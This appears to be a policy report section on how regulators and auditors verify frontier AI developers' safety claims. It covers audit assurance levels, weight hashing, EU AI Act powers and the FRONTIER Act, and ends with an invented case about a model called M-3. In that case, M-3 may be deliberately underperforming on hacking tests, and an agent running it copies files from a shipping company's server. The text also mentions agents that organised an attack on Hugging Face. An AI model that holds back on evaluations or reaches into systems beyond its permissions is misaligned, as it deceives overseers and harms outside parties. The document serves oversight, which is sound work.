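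A regulator can also use two independent records to estimate how much is missing from both. Suppose a developer's safety team lists 40 incidents in a year, its security team lists 30, and 24 are on both lists. The safety team found 24 of the security team's 30, or 80%. If it found the same share of all incidents, there were 40 / 0.8 = 50. The two lists contain 46 different incidents, so about four are on neither. If both teams rely on the same alarm, they will tend to miss the same incidents, and the true total will be higher than this estimate.

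The regulator should also draw its own samples. If a developer picks which 20 transcripts to hand over, it will probably not pick the worst. The developer can instead number all its transcripts and fix the list before the regulator chooses at random. The list may be incomplete, so the regulator should also sample from the records of the software that assigns work to chips. It could take 30 jobs and ask which listed test or training run each one belonged to. A job that nobody can explain may be a test that the developer left off the list.

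Tracing one claim back to the raw data takes days, so it makes sense to choose the claim on which the decision depends. To check a hacking score, an examiner would collect the transcripts and the grading program and recalculate the score. Even accurate data can be weak evidence. In the review of Anthropic's February report that found the missing survey answer, METR also objected to how the survey framed its questions and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys.

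An examiner sometimes has to ask for evidence that the report doesn't contain. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR then obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR did not think its practices at the time would hold up against a developer trying to game the review.

Interviews are harder to manipulate if the regulator talks to staff separately, without a manager in the room, and asks everyone the same questions. "Which result worried you most before the launch?" is a good question because it doesn't suggest an answer. If three of five engineers name a test that isn't in the report, the regulator can request its results next. Agreement between staff is less informative, since the company may have prepared them together.

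Employees can also report things that the regulator never thought to ask about. Suppose 50 people know of a serious concealment and each has a 2% chance of reporting it in a given year. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 5%, that chance rises to 92%. When only two people know, the same protection raises it only from 4% to 10%.

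Many employees have signed nondisclosure agreements. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* covers researchers at Google DeepMind who want to be released from theirs. A regulator needs only a rule that no such agreement can stop employees from speaking to it, even if they still can't speak publicly. The regulator should treat what they report as a lead, because an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge.

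Penalties for false statements make all the other checks more effective. If a company gains G from a lie and the regulator has a probability p of proving it, the fine must exceed G / p for the company to lose money on average by lying. If a lie is worth $100 million and the chance of proof is 20%, the fine must exceed $500 million. Better checks that raise the chance to 50% lower this threshold to $200 million. New York's maximum of $3 million for a repeat violation is far too low to deter such a lie, even if proof were certain.

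Writing a penalty for false reports into law is easy, but proving in court that someone lied can take years. Requiring a named executive to sign each report would help, because a fine on the company may not penalize the person who lied. The law should also exempt companies from penalties when they promptly correct honest mistakes, or staff will learn to write less down.

A company may refuse to hand over information. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, recommend that an auditor then draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors already do, unless the company has an adequate reason for refusing. They also want a fair process for settling disputes, since a company may have good grounds to resist a broad request.

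### Whether the tested model is the one in use

A truthful test report is of little use if the company releases a different model. A regulator can check the weights with a cryptographic fingerprint, or hash, like those used to search training data for leaked test questions. One common method turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight gives a completely different string, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same one. The string doesn't reveal the weights, so the developer can share it freely. The check has three steps:

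1. Before a test, the testers calculate the hash of the weights they are about to use.
2. The developer declares the hash of the version it releases.
3. An inspector later picks some of the servers that answer customers, without warning, and calculates the hash again.

At one gigabyte a second, a terabyte of weights takes about 17 minutes.

Matching hashes prove that the files are identical, but not that the servers are using them. A dishonest company could keep the right file on a server's disk and load a different one into the server's chips. To catch this, the inspector needs to control the program that reads the chips' memory, or rely on hardware that signs a record of what it has loaded, as a secure enclave does.

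An honest company can also change a product's behaviour without changing the file:

| Change | Does the hash of the main weights change? | Does behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|
| A new system prompt, filter or tool | No | Often |
| Fine-tuning that stores added weights in a separate file | No | Yes |
| The same weights stored with 8 bits each instead of 16 | Yes | Usually only slightly |
| Some requests go to a different model on other servers | No, on the servers inspected | Yes |

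The regulator should therefore ask for a separate hash of every part, including added weights, prompts, filters, tools and settings. It can then see which part has changed and decide whether the change calls for a new test. Developers adjust prompts too often for a full retest each time.

Without access to the servers, a regulator can compare the answers of the tested model with those of the public product. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different answers, and the comparison has to be between frequencies. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question in 62% of 1,000 attempts and the product does so in 55%. The standard error of the difference is:

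√(0.585 × 0.415 × 2/1,000) = 0.022

The gap of 7 percentage points is 3.2 standard errors, which would happen by chance about once in 700 comparisons if the models were the same. With only 100 attempts per model, the same gap would be one standard error, too small to show that the models differ. If the regulator compares many questions, it also has to allow for the few that will differ by chance.

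Partial substitution is much harder to detect. If the company sends 5% of requests to a cheaper model that outputs "yes" 20% of the time, the product's overall "yes" rate falls only from 62% to 59.9%. Testers would need about 8,500 attempts on each side for an 80% chance of detecting the drop, with a 5% false-alarm rate.

The testers should use ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognised their queries could answer them with the tested model. A difference doesn't prove bad faith, since a new prompt or number format could cause it. A model that behaves differently only on rare inputs would pass, and a company that swapped individual answers, as Goyal and colleagues simulated, might pass too.

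### Four levels of assurance

An audit report should tell its readers which of these possibilities the auditors ruled out. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. At each higher level, auditors see more of the company and take less on trust:

| Level | Time and rough cost | Typical access, added to the level before | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
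| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Several versions of a model through an interface, chain of thought, word probabilities, filters that auditors can switch off, written statements from the company | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed models, any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Grey-box access, samples of training and test logs, compute records, part of the training data, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples, hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
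| AAL-3, high | Several years, several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, the training data, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Tampered monitoring or hardware, collusion between several parties |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, inspection of weights and hardware, several independent teams, short-notice visits | New ways of cheating that the designers did not foresee |

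Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if major investment began soon.

Their examples of possible findings help match an audit level to a decision. After three weeks of testing through an interface, an AAL-1 audit might find no evidence that a system can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 audit might confirm that a company followed its own rule for approving a release. Auditors would need AAL-3 to state that there had been no undisclosed training runs above a threshold.

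The lower two levels are much better at detecting mistakes than deliberate deception. An AAL-2 audit can find that a company reported only its most favourable results, and it includes a statistical check that the tested model is the one in use. But its auditors assume that the company is not actively deceiving them, so a clean AAL-2 report shouldn't reassure a regulator that has reason to suspect fraud. Nobody can yet provide audits at the levels designed to catch fraud. Until someone can, the regulator will have to rely more on whistleblowers, penalties and its own powers of investigation.

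METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 doesn't fit neatly into one level. The interviews and internal data resemble AAL-2, but METR didn't have access to the unreleased models, and even AAL-1 would normally include access to the system being audited. As with "grey-box access", naming a level doesn't replace listing what the auditor could access.

None of the levels requires the regulator to take away a copy of the weights. Even at AAL-4, which might one day be used to verify a treaty, inspectors could examine the weights on site.

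The framework has an obvious source of bias, because several of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies and would gain from mandatory audits. Its descriptions of what audits at each level can detect are expert judgments, and the paper doesn't measure how often those audits would find a real problem.

### Civil servants, licensed auditors and embedded evaluators

Government testers can have legal powers to demand access, can see classified information about threats, and don't need the company's business. But they are vulnerable to political pressure. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that staff at the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), apparently the new name of the American testing body CAISI, were reporting informally to a White House office. If that office wants a launch to go ahead, an official may find it harder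 to record a bad result. Governments also struggle to hire people with the necessary skills.

Private auditors could pay higher salaries and work for several governments. Some legislative proposals, such as the FRONTIER Act with its outside verifiers, already rely on private organisations for part of this work. The danger is that a company will hire whichever auditor is most lenient. Brundage and colleagues propose several remedies:

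- auditors disclose their financial ties to the companies they audit
- standard contracts stop companies from shopping around for a favourable auditor
- staff wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry
- a separate body accredits auditors and can withdraw the accreditation

AAL-3 would also require someone other than the company to pay the auditor. For example, the regulator could collect a levy from all frontier developers and use it to pay auditors.

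Embedded evaluators work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions as people make them and ask staff about a result the same day. An auditor who arrives after the launch has to reconstruct all of this from documents. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) announced such an arrangement with the consulting company Accenture. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work, which includes testing models and their safeguards and assessing alignment. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this kind of evaluation.

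Anthropic acknowledged that there were no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to fund them. The following month, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) said that evaluators should have expertise and be independent, which means holding no equity in the company and not depending on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's money, but the new evaluation business might not survive without it. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so it benefits commercially when they have confidence in the technology.

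The October update also announced that a team from METR had begun work with employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the team's six members company equipment and office space. METR has much more experience of frontier models than most auditors, but its independence is in dispute too. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. These ties might make an evaluator too pessimistic, and dependence on a company might make it too lenient. METR's reviews have both supported and criticised Anthropic's claims.

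Capture can happen without money. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is unusually frank about this. METR's need for good working relationships with the companies affected the project's design and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, which a regulator would want. METR still stands by its conclusions.

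A regulator could reduce the pressure by choosing the embedded team itself and preventing the company from dismissing them. Goyal and colleagues describe a choice between a few embedded evaluators with deep access and many outside auditors with more independence but less access. A regulator can use both. The embedded team would know where to look, and outsiders with no relationship to protect could repeat some of its tests.

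However, independence can't make up for a lack of good methods. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports doubts about both the state of the science and the independence of the field. The EconoTimes article reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, believes expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

### What reviewers may publish

Evaluators inside a company will learn valuable secrets, and Reuters reports that the companies worry about evaluators taking these to rivals. The measures under discussion in October included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The bar is reasonable for individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would waste scarce skills. Having an employee present would be more harmful, because company staff are unlikely to criticise a launch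 in front of a colleague who may report back.

The worry about leaks has some basis. METR (2026) regarded its two security incidents that year as near misses and increased its spending on security. But whether an evaluator can keep information secure is a separate question from who controls its conclusions.

Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*, reports that until at least 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all its work, since evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. The terms vary considerably:

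| Arrangement | What the company could do | What readers could learn about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies, early 2026 | Redact or anonymise its own information, or withdraw silently before approving any of it | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant to its conclusions |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Whether Anthropic had redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
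| Evaluators new to Anthropic | Review and sign off the report | Nothing that Anthropic did not approve |
| OpenAI's usual terms, by its own account | Remove secret details | Whether it had made large cuts |

The right to withdraw silently is the most misleading of these terms. Readers of METR's pilot can't tell whether a fifth company took part, saw an unfavourable draft and left. If companies with bad results are more likely to leave, the published reports will make the industry look safer than it is. Requiring evaluators to announce every assessment when it begins would solve this without revealing any secrets.

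A company's right to approve an evaluator's report is also hard to reconcile with the evaluator's independence. Anthropic defends this right as a temporary measure while new evaluators learn how its models work. But a company can prevent factual errors by commenting on a draft, without having a veto. In METR's pilot, the companies saw the public report a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR made minor corrections and additions in response to their comments.

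Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, questions the emphasis on verification. Companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are often too vague to prove or disprove, so she wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Other companies could then copy safety methods that work, and independent scientists could help set standards. These scientists could also judge the evaluators, which they can't do if an evaluator publishes only its overall verdict. That would make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly evaluator.

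Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable. Where outside scientists can't see the evidence, someone else has to check the evaluator's reasoning. At AAL-3, Brundage and colleagues would give that job to an oversight body that receives the unredacted reports and can inspect the audit.

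## Putting a request together in stages

A regulator can start with records that are easy to obtain and ask for deeper access only when a finding justifies it. EU law already allows this. A bill in the US House of Representatives would instead give private verifiers access before any question arises.

### The European order

The European Commission's first power is to ask a provider for the documents that the AI Act requires it to keep, and for anything else needed to assess whether the provider complies. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission's *Article 91* page gives the official text.

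The next power is to evaluate the model itself, under the European Commission's *Article 92*. The AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, and it needs one of two grounds:

- It may assess whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient.
- It may investigate EU-wide risks from a model in the Act's "systemic risk" class, which would include the imaginary model of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. It doesn't have to show that the information was insufficient. An alert from the Act's scientific panel is the typical reason, but the office can act without one.

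The office may hold a formal dialogue with the provider before either step. Before an evaluation, it can use the dialogue to ask about internal tests and safeguards. The office doesn't have to hold a dialogue, so a provider can't insist on one to gain time.

Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, says the second ground depends on an alert and that the maximum fine for refusing access is 1% of turnover. The official text contains neither the alert requirement nor the 1% cap. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine for a misleading answer or a refusal of access is the same as for any other violation, 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $10 billion, that is $300 million, which would deter the $100 million lie in the earlier example if the chance of proof were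 50%, but not if it were 20%.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, specifies how much access an evaluation can involve. The access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" and may include source code, weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can set a minimum connection speed and make the provider turn off logging that would record the tests. One of the best arguments for holding a copy of the weights is that it keeps the provider from recording the tests. Turning off logging weakens that argument, though the testers would have to trust that the provider had done it. The regulation doesn't specify whether access to weights means receiving a copy or using them on the provider's machines.

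After an evaluation, the European Commission can require changes under *Article 93*. It can order a provider to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model where "necessary and appropriate", and make a provider's promises binding.

### How the Commission had used its powers by December 2026

The European Commission calls informal compliance talks its "first tool of choice" in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that these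 covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and monitoring after release. More than 30 companies got questions about copyright.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the August requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal talks with the AI Office. By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The companies may have granted this access voluntarily, since Cornelißen doesn't link it to Article 92.

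After its October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, the Commission sent them more questions. These covered the number of incidents, where they affected the EU, what the companies had changed since, and reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Stanciuc reports that in early December a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. That suggests it had not yet used Article 92 against either company.

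The Commission may also face a legal challenge, because the Act exempts research and the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act covers such failures.

### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, would rely on regular reports, audits and licensed private verifiers. It has three tiers, and each adds to the duties of the one before:

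| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months | Publish a safety framework, hire an outside auditor every year, and summarise the risks of internal use, normally every quarter |
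| Very large frontier developer | Had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period | Retain a licensed verifier to assess its safety continuously, including its internal use of models |

The verifier could see unredacted records, interview staff and examine systems whenever its assessment reasonably required it. It would report at least every six months, to the government and the developer at the same time, and would have to disclose any material limits on its access. The government could read the unredacted report and its supporting material, and could order an extra assessment after an incident or to check a finding. The clause on access doesn't mention weights, though "systems" could include them.

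This design avoids the delay of negotiating access for each question, because an independent verifier already knows the company. But the government would depend on the verifier's skill, and the developer would choose the verifier. The bill is also stricter about incidents than California's law, because any loss of control of a frontier model would count as one, even if nobody was hurt.

If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could restrict its development, release or internal use. Rep. Trahan's office says a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding.

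Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with sponsors from both parties, and the House referred it to two committees that day. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no later action. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, a member will have to introduce it again.

### An invented case

Suppose the imaginary developer has finished its run of 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP and plans to release the model, M-3, on 1 September. Its previous model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, and M-3 completes 38. The FRONTIER Act would not treat M-3 as a frontier model, because it was trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, so the example uses powers like the EU's and assumes they clearly apply before release and to internal use.

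| Stage | Purpose | Form of access | Regulator's staff and time (estimates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing report | Notice a large change early | A short form every quarter | One person for two days |
| Records before release | Check the reported scores | Transcripts, settings, interviews | Two people for one week |
| Tests before release | Find out what customers could do | An interface, with a helpful-only version | Four people for four weeks |
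| Deeper test, if needed | Find out whether M-3 has a hidden ability | Fine-tuning on the developer's machines | Three people for three weeks |
| Order after an incident | Establish what happened and why | Logs, the preserved model, training tasks, interviews | Eight people for eight weeks |

The three steps before release take 27 weeks of work, which costs about $156,000 at the $300,000 annual salary used earlier. If five developers each released two models a year and every model needed all three steps, the regulator would need about six full-time testers. This estimate covers only hacking and excludes work on incidents. For comparison, Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

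**The standing report.** This is what the developer files on 30 June, with an executive's signature:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Training runs | 3.6 × 10^25 operations, 1 March to 22 April. Next run: 2 × 10^26, starting within six months |
| Models in internal use | M-3 (hash attached), open to most staff since 18 May. It can change internal code but has no internet access |
| Agreed hacking test | 38 of 100 tasks, up from 12. Five attempts per task, safeguards off |
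| Other tests | A list of 41, including six that staff stopped early |
| Compute | Experiments 45%, final training runs 20%, internal use 10%, customers 25% |
| Incidents | Three minor ones, described in an annex |
| Next release | M-3, on 1 September |

The developer might need 80 hours a quarter to prepare this, close to the burden the US Commerce Department expected from its abandoned rule. The regulator has announced that it will look more closely at any model whose score on an agreed test doubles, and M-3's score has tripled.

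**The request before release.** The regulator writes on 3 July:

1. We must decide whether you may release M-3 on 1 September, and on what conditions. The decision rests on your claim that a customer without expert skills cannot use M-3 to find and exploit unknown weaknesses in widely used software.
2. By 10 July, send us the transcripts, grading program and settings behind the scores of 12 and 38. List every hacking test you have run on any version since 1 March, including tests you stopped.
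3. In the same week, let us interview five engineers of our choice, separately and without a manager.
4. From 13 July to 7 August, give our four testers access through an interface to M-3 and to a helpful-only version. Let them read the chain of thought, switch the filters on and off, and run 50 attempts at once.
5. Do not log or keep the testers' questions.
6. Keep every version of M-3, your previous model and the software needed to run them until we release you from this duty.

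Under EU law this would be two requests on separate legal bases. Items 2 and 3 would be a request under Article 91 for information about compliance. That article doesn't mention interviews, so they might require the engineers' consent. Items 4 and 5 would be part of an evaluation under Article 92, on the ground of systemic risk. The office could therefore send both requests at once, without first having to find the answers to items 2 and 3 insufficient.

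**Findings that justify a deeper step.** The regulator decides before the tests begin what each result would lead to:

| Finding | Next step | Staff and time (estimates) |
|---|---|---|
| The scores don't match the transcripts, or an engineer mentions a test that isn't on the list | Sample jobs from the developer's scheduling records and interview more staff | Two people for one week |
| M-3 does much worse on secret tasks than on public ones | Have the developer search the training data for the public tasks | One person for one week |
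| M-3 can do each part of a task but rarely finishes the whole | Fine-tune it on the developer's machines | Three people for three weeks |
| M-3 misbehaves mainly in runs where it doesn't mention being tested | Make the tests more realistic, then read activations on the developer's machines | Two people for two weeks |
| Testers can complete many attacks with the safeguards on | Block or restrict the release without asking for more access | None |

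The last row saves the most work. If ordinary customers could already carry out attacks, reading M-3's activations wouldn't change the decision.

In the first week, the examiners learn that the developer improved its scaffold between the two tests. When they run the old model with the new scaffold, it completes 21 tasks, so the scaffold accounts for 9 of the 26 extra successes. M-3 completes 24 of 60 secret tasks, or 40%, which gives no sign that it had memorised the public ones.

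The third row then applies. M-3 succeeds 90% of the time at each step of a four-step attack when testers set the steps separately. If the steps were independent, it would complete about 66% of whole attacks (0.9^4), but it completes 15%, and the transcripts show no broken tools. M-3 might be bad at long tasks or underperforming on purpose, and more testing through the interface is unlikely to show which.

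Three examiners fine-tune a temporary copy of M-3 at the developer's offices from 10 to 28 August. The fine-tuned copy completes 58% of attacks it hasn't seen before. A weaker model given the same fine-tuning improves only from 2% to 4%, so M-3 probably had most of the ability already. The result doesn't prove that M-3 held back deliberately, but the regulator can make its decision without knowing whether it did.

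In July, the testers completed only one of the 60 secret tasks with the safeguards on. The regulator allows the release on three conditions: customers can't fine-tune M-3, the developer must report any change to the filters, and the developer must protect the weights as if the 58% were the true figure, because a thief could fine-tune them.

**The order after an incident.** On 20 November a shipping company reports that an agent from the developer's network has copied files from its server. The agent was running M-3 for the developer's own staff. The regulator orders the developer to:

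1. stop deleting anything connected with M-3 immediately, including logs, messages between agents, saved weights and training tasks
2. identify within 24 hours every model version involved, the permissions each agent had and the person who approved them
3. hand over within five days the logs of every agent that shared a network or storage with the one that copied the files, from 1 to 20 November, whether or not they mention the shipping company
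4. keep M-3 available on machines without an internet connection, so that investigators can replay the incident
5. supply within ten days the training tasks in which M-3 got into a machine it wasn't supposed to use, with the scores it received.

The third item is broad because OpenAI's first, narrower search for transcripts missed agents that had organised the attack on Hugging Face. The regulator also asks the shipping company for its server records to check whether the developer's logs are complete.

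Eight people working for eight weeks would cost about $370,000 in salaries. Having AI models read 2,000 transcripts would add about $600,000, at roughly $300 per transcript, the rate in METR's work at OpenAI. Having the models read a random sample first would reduce the transcript cost.

An order to stop using M-3 needs a separate legal basis, because it restricts the company instead of asking for information. The EU regulation allows urgent interim measures if there is a risk of serious damage and the Commission has a prima facie case that the provider broke the law. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would require a much greater danger, such as more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

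### When to ask for the weights

The regulator in this case never held a copy of the weights. A request for a copy should pass four tests:

- It names the question that the copy would help to answer.
- It names a method that needs the weights.
- The regulator has people who can apply the method, and the chips to do it.
- No safer route would answer the question.

A request to use the weights on the developer's machines needs to pass only the first three tests, since this is usually the safer option. The EU's requirement that access be "appropriate" arguably covers the first two, and the principle of proportionality covers the fourth. The third is easy to forget because a lack of engineers at the regulator doesn't make a request unlawful.

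The regulator considers one request for a copy of M-3 in July. It considers another after the developer goes bankrupt two weeks into the November investigation, with ten days left before the developer's cloud provider shuts down the machines.

| Test | "Send us the weights so that we can assess cyber risk" | "Transfer M-3 to the national laboratory so that we can finish replaying the incident" |
|---|---|---|
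| Named question | No, "cyber risk" could mean anything | Yes: does M-3 still copy the files when told that the server belongs to a real company? |
| Method that needs the weights | None given | Running M-3 from the point in the logs just before the intrusion |
| People able to apply it | Four testers, none of whom has run a model this large | Two engineers who have already run M-3 on site, and the laboratory's chips |
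| No safer route | Fails, because the developer offers an interface and on-site fine-tuning | Passes, because the developer's machines are about to go and nobody made a sealed deposit |
| Result | Refuse | Approve, on isolated machines, with a date for deletion |

The first request would still fail the fourth test even if the regulator named the question about hidden ability, named fine-tuning as the method, and hired the engineers, because the examiners can do the same work at the developer's offices. The second request would fail too if the buyer of the bankrupt company agreed to keep the machines running.

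### Common drafting errors

Most bad requests are too vague or leave out something the examiners will need:

| Wording | What goes wrong | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| "All safety information" | The developer chooses what to send, or sends far too much | The claim in dispute and the records behind it |
| "Your latest model" | The model changes before the tests begin | A version and its hash |
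| "Grey-box access" | Experts disagree about what this includes | A list, such as word probabilities and one hidden layer |
| "Your evaluation results" | The developer leaves out abandoned tests | Every test since a given date, with transcripts |
| "Access for 20 days" | A low rate limit wastes most of the time | The number of days and of simultaneous attempts |
| "Logs that mention the victim" | Agents that helped without naming the victim are missing | Logs of all agents on the same network in that period |

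Choosing the wrong legal ground can also cause delay. If the AI Office justifies an evaluation only by the need to check compliance, the provider can argue that its written answers were enough. When the concern is a dangerous ability, the office should rely on systemic risk from the start.

The choice of experts can cause a similar problem. The EU regulation requires the Commission to consider whether an outside expert has had a contract with any provider in the previous 12 months. Many of the people with the most experience of frontier models have had such a contract, so the Commission should settle who will do the work before it sets a deadline. The regulation allows the Commission to keep a standing list of experts for this purpose. The AI Office has also used the European Commission's *Call for participants* to seek advice on evaluations inside companies.
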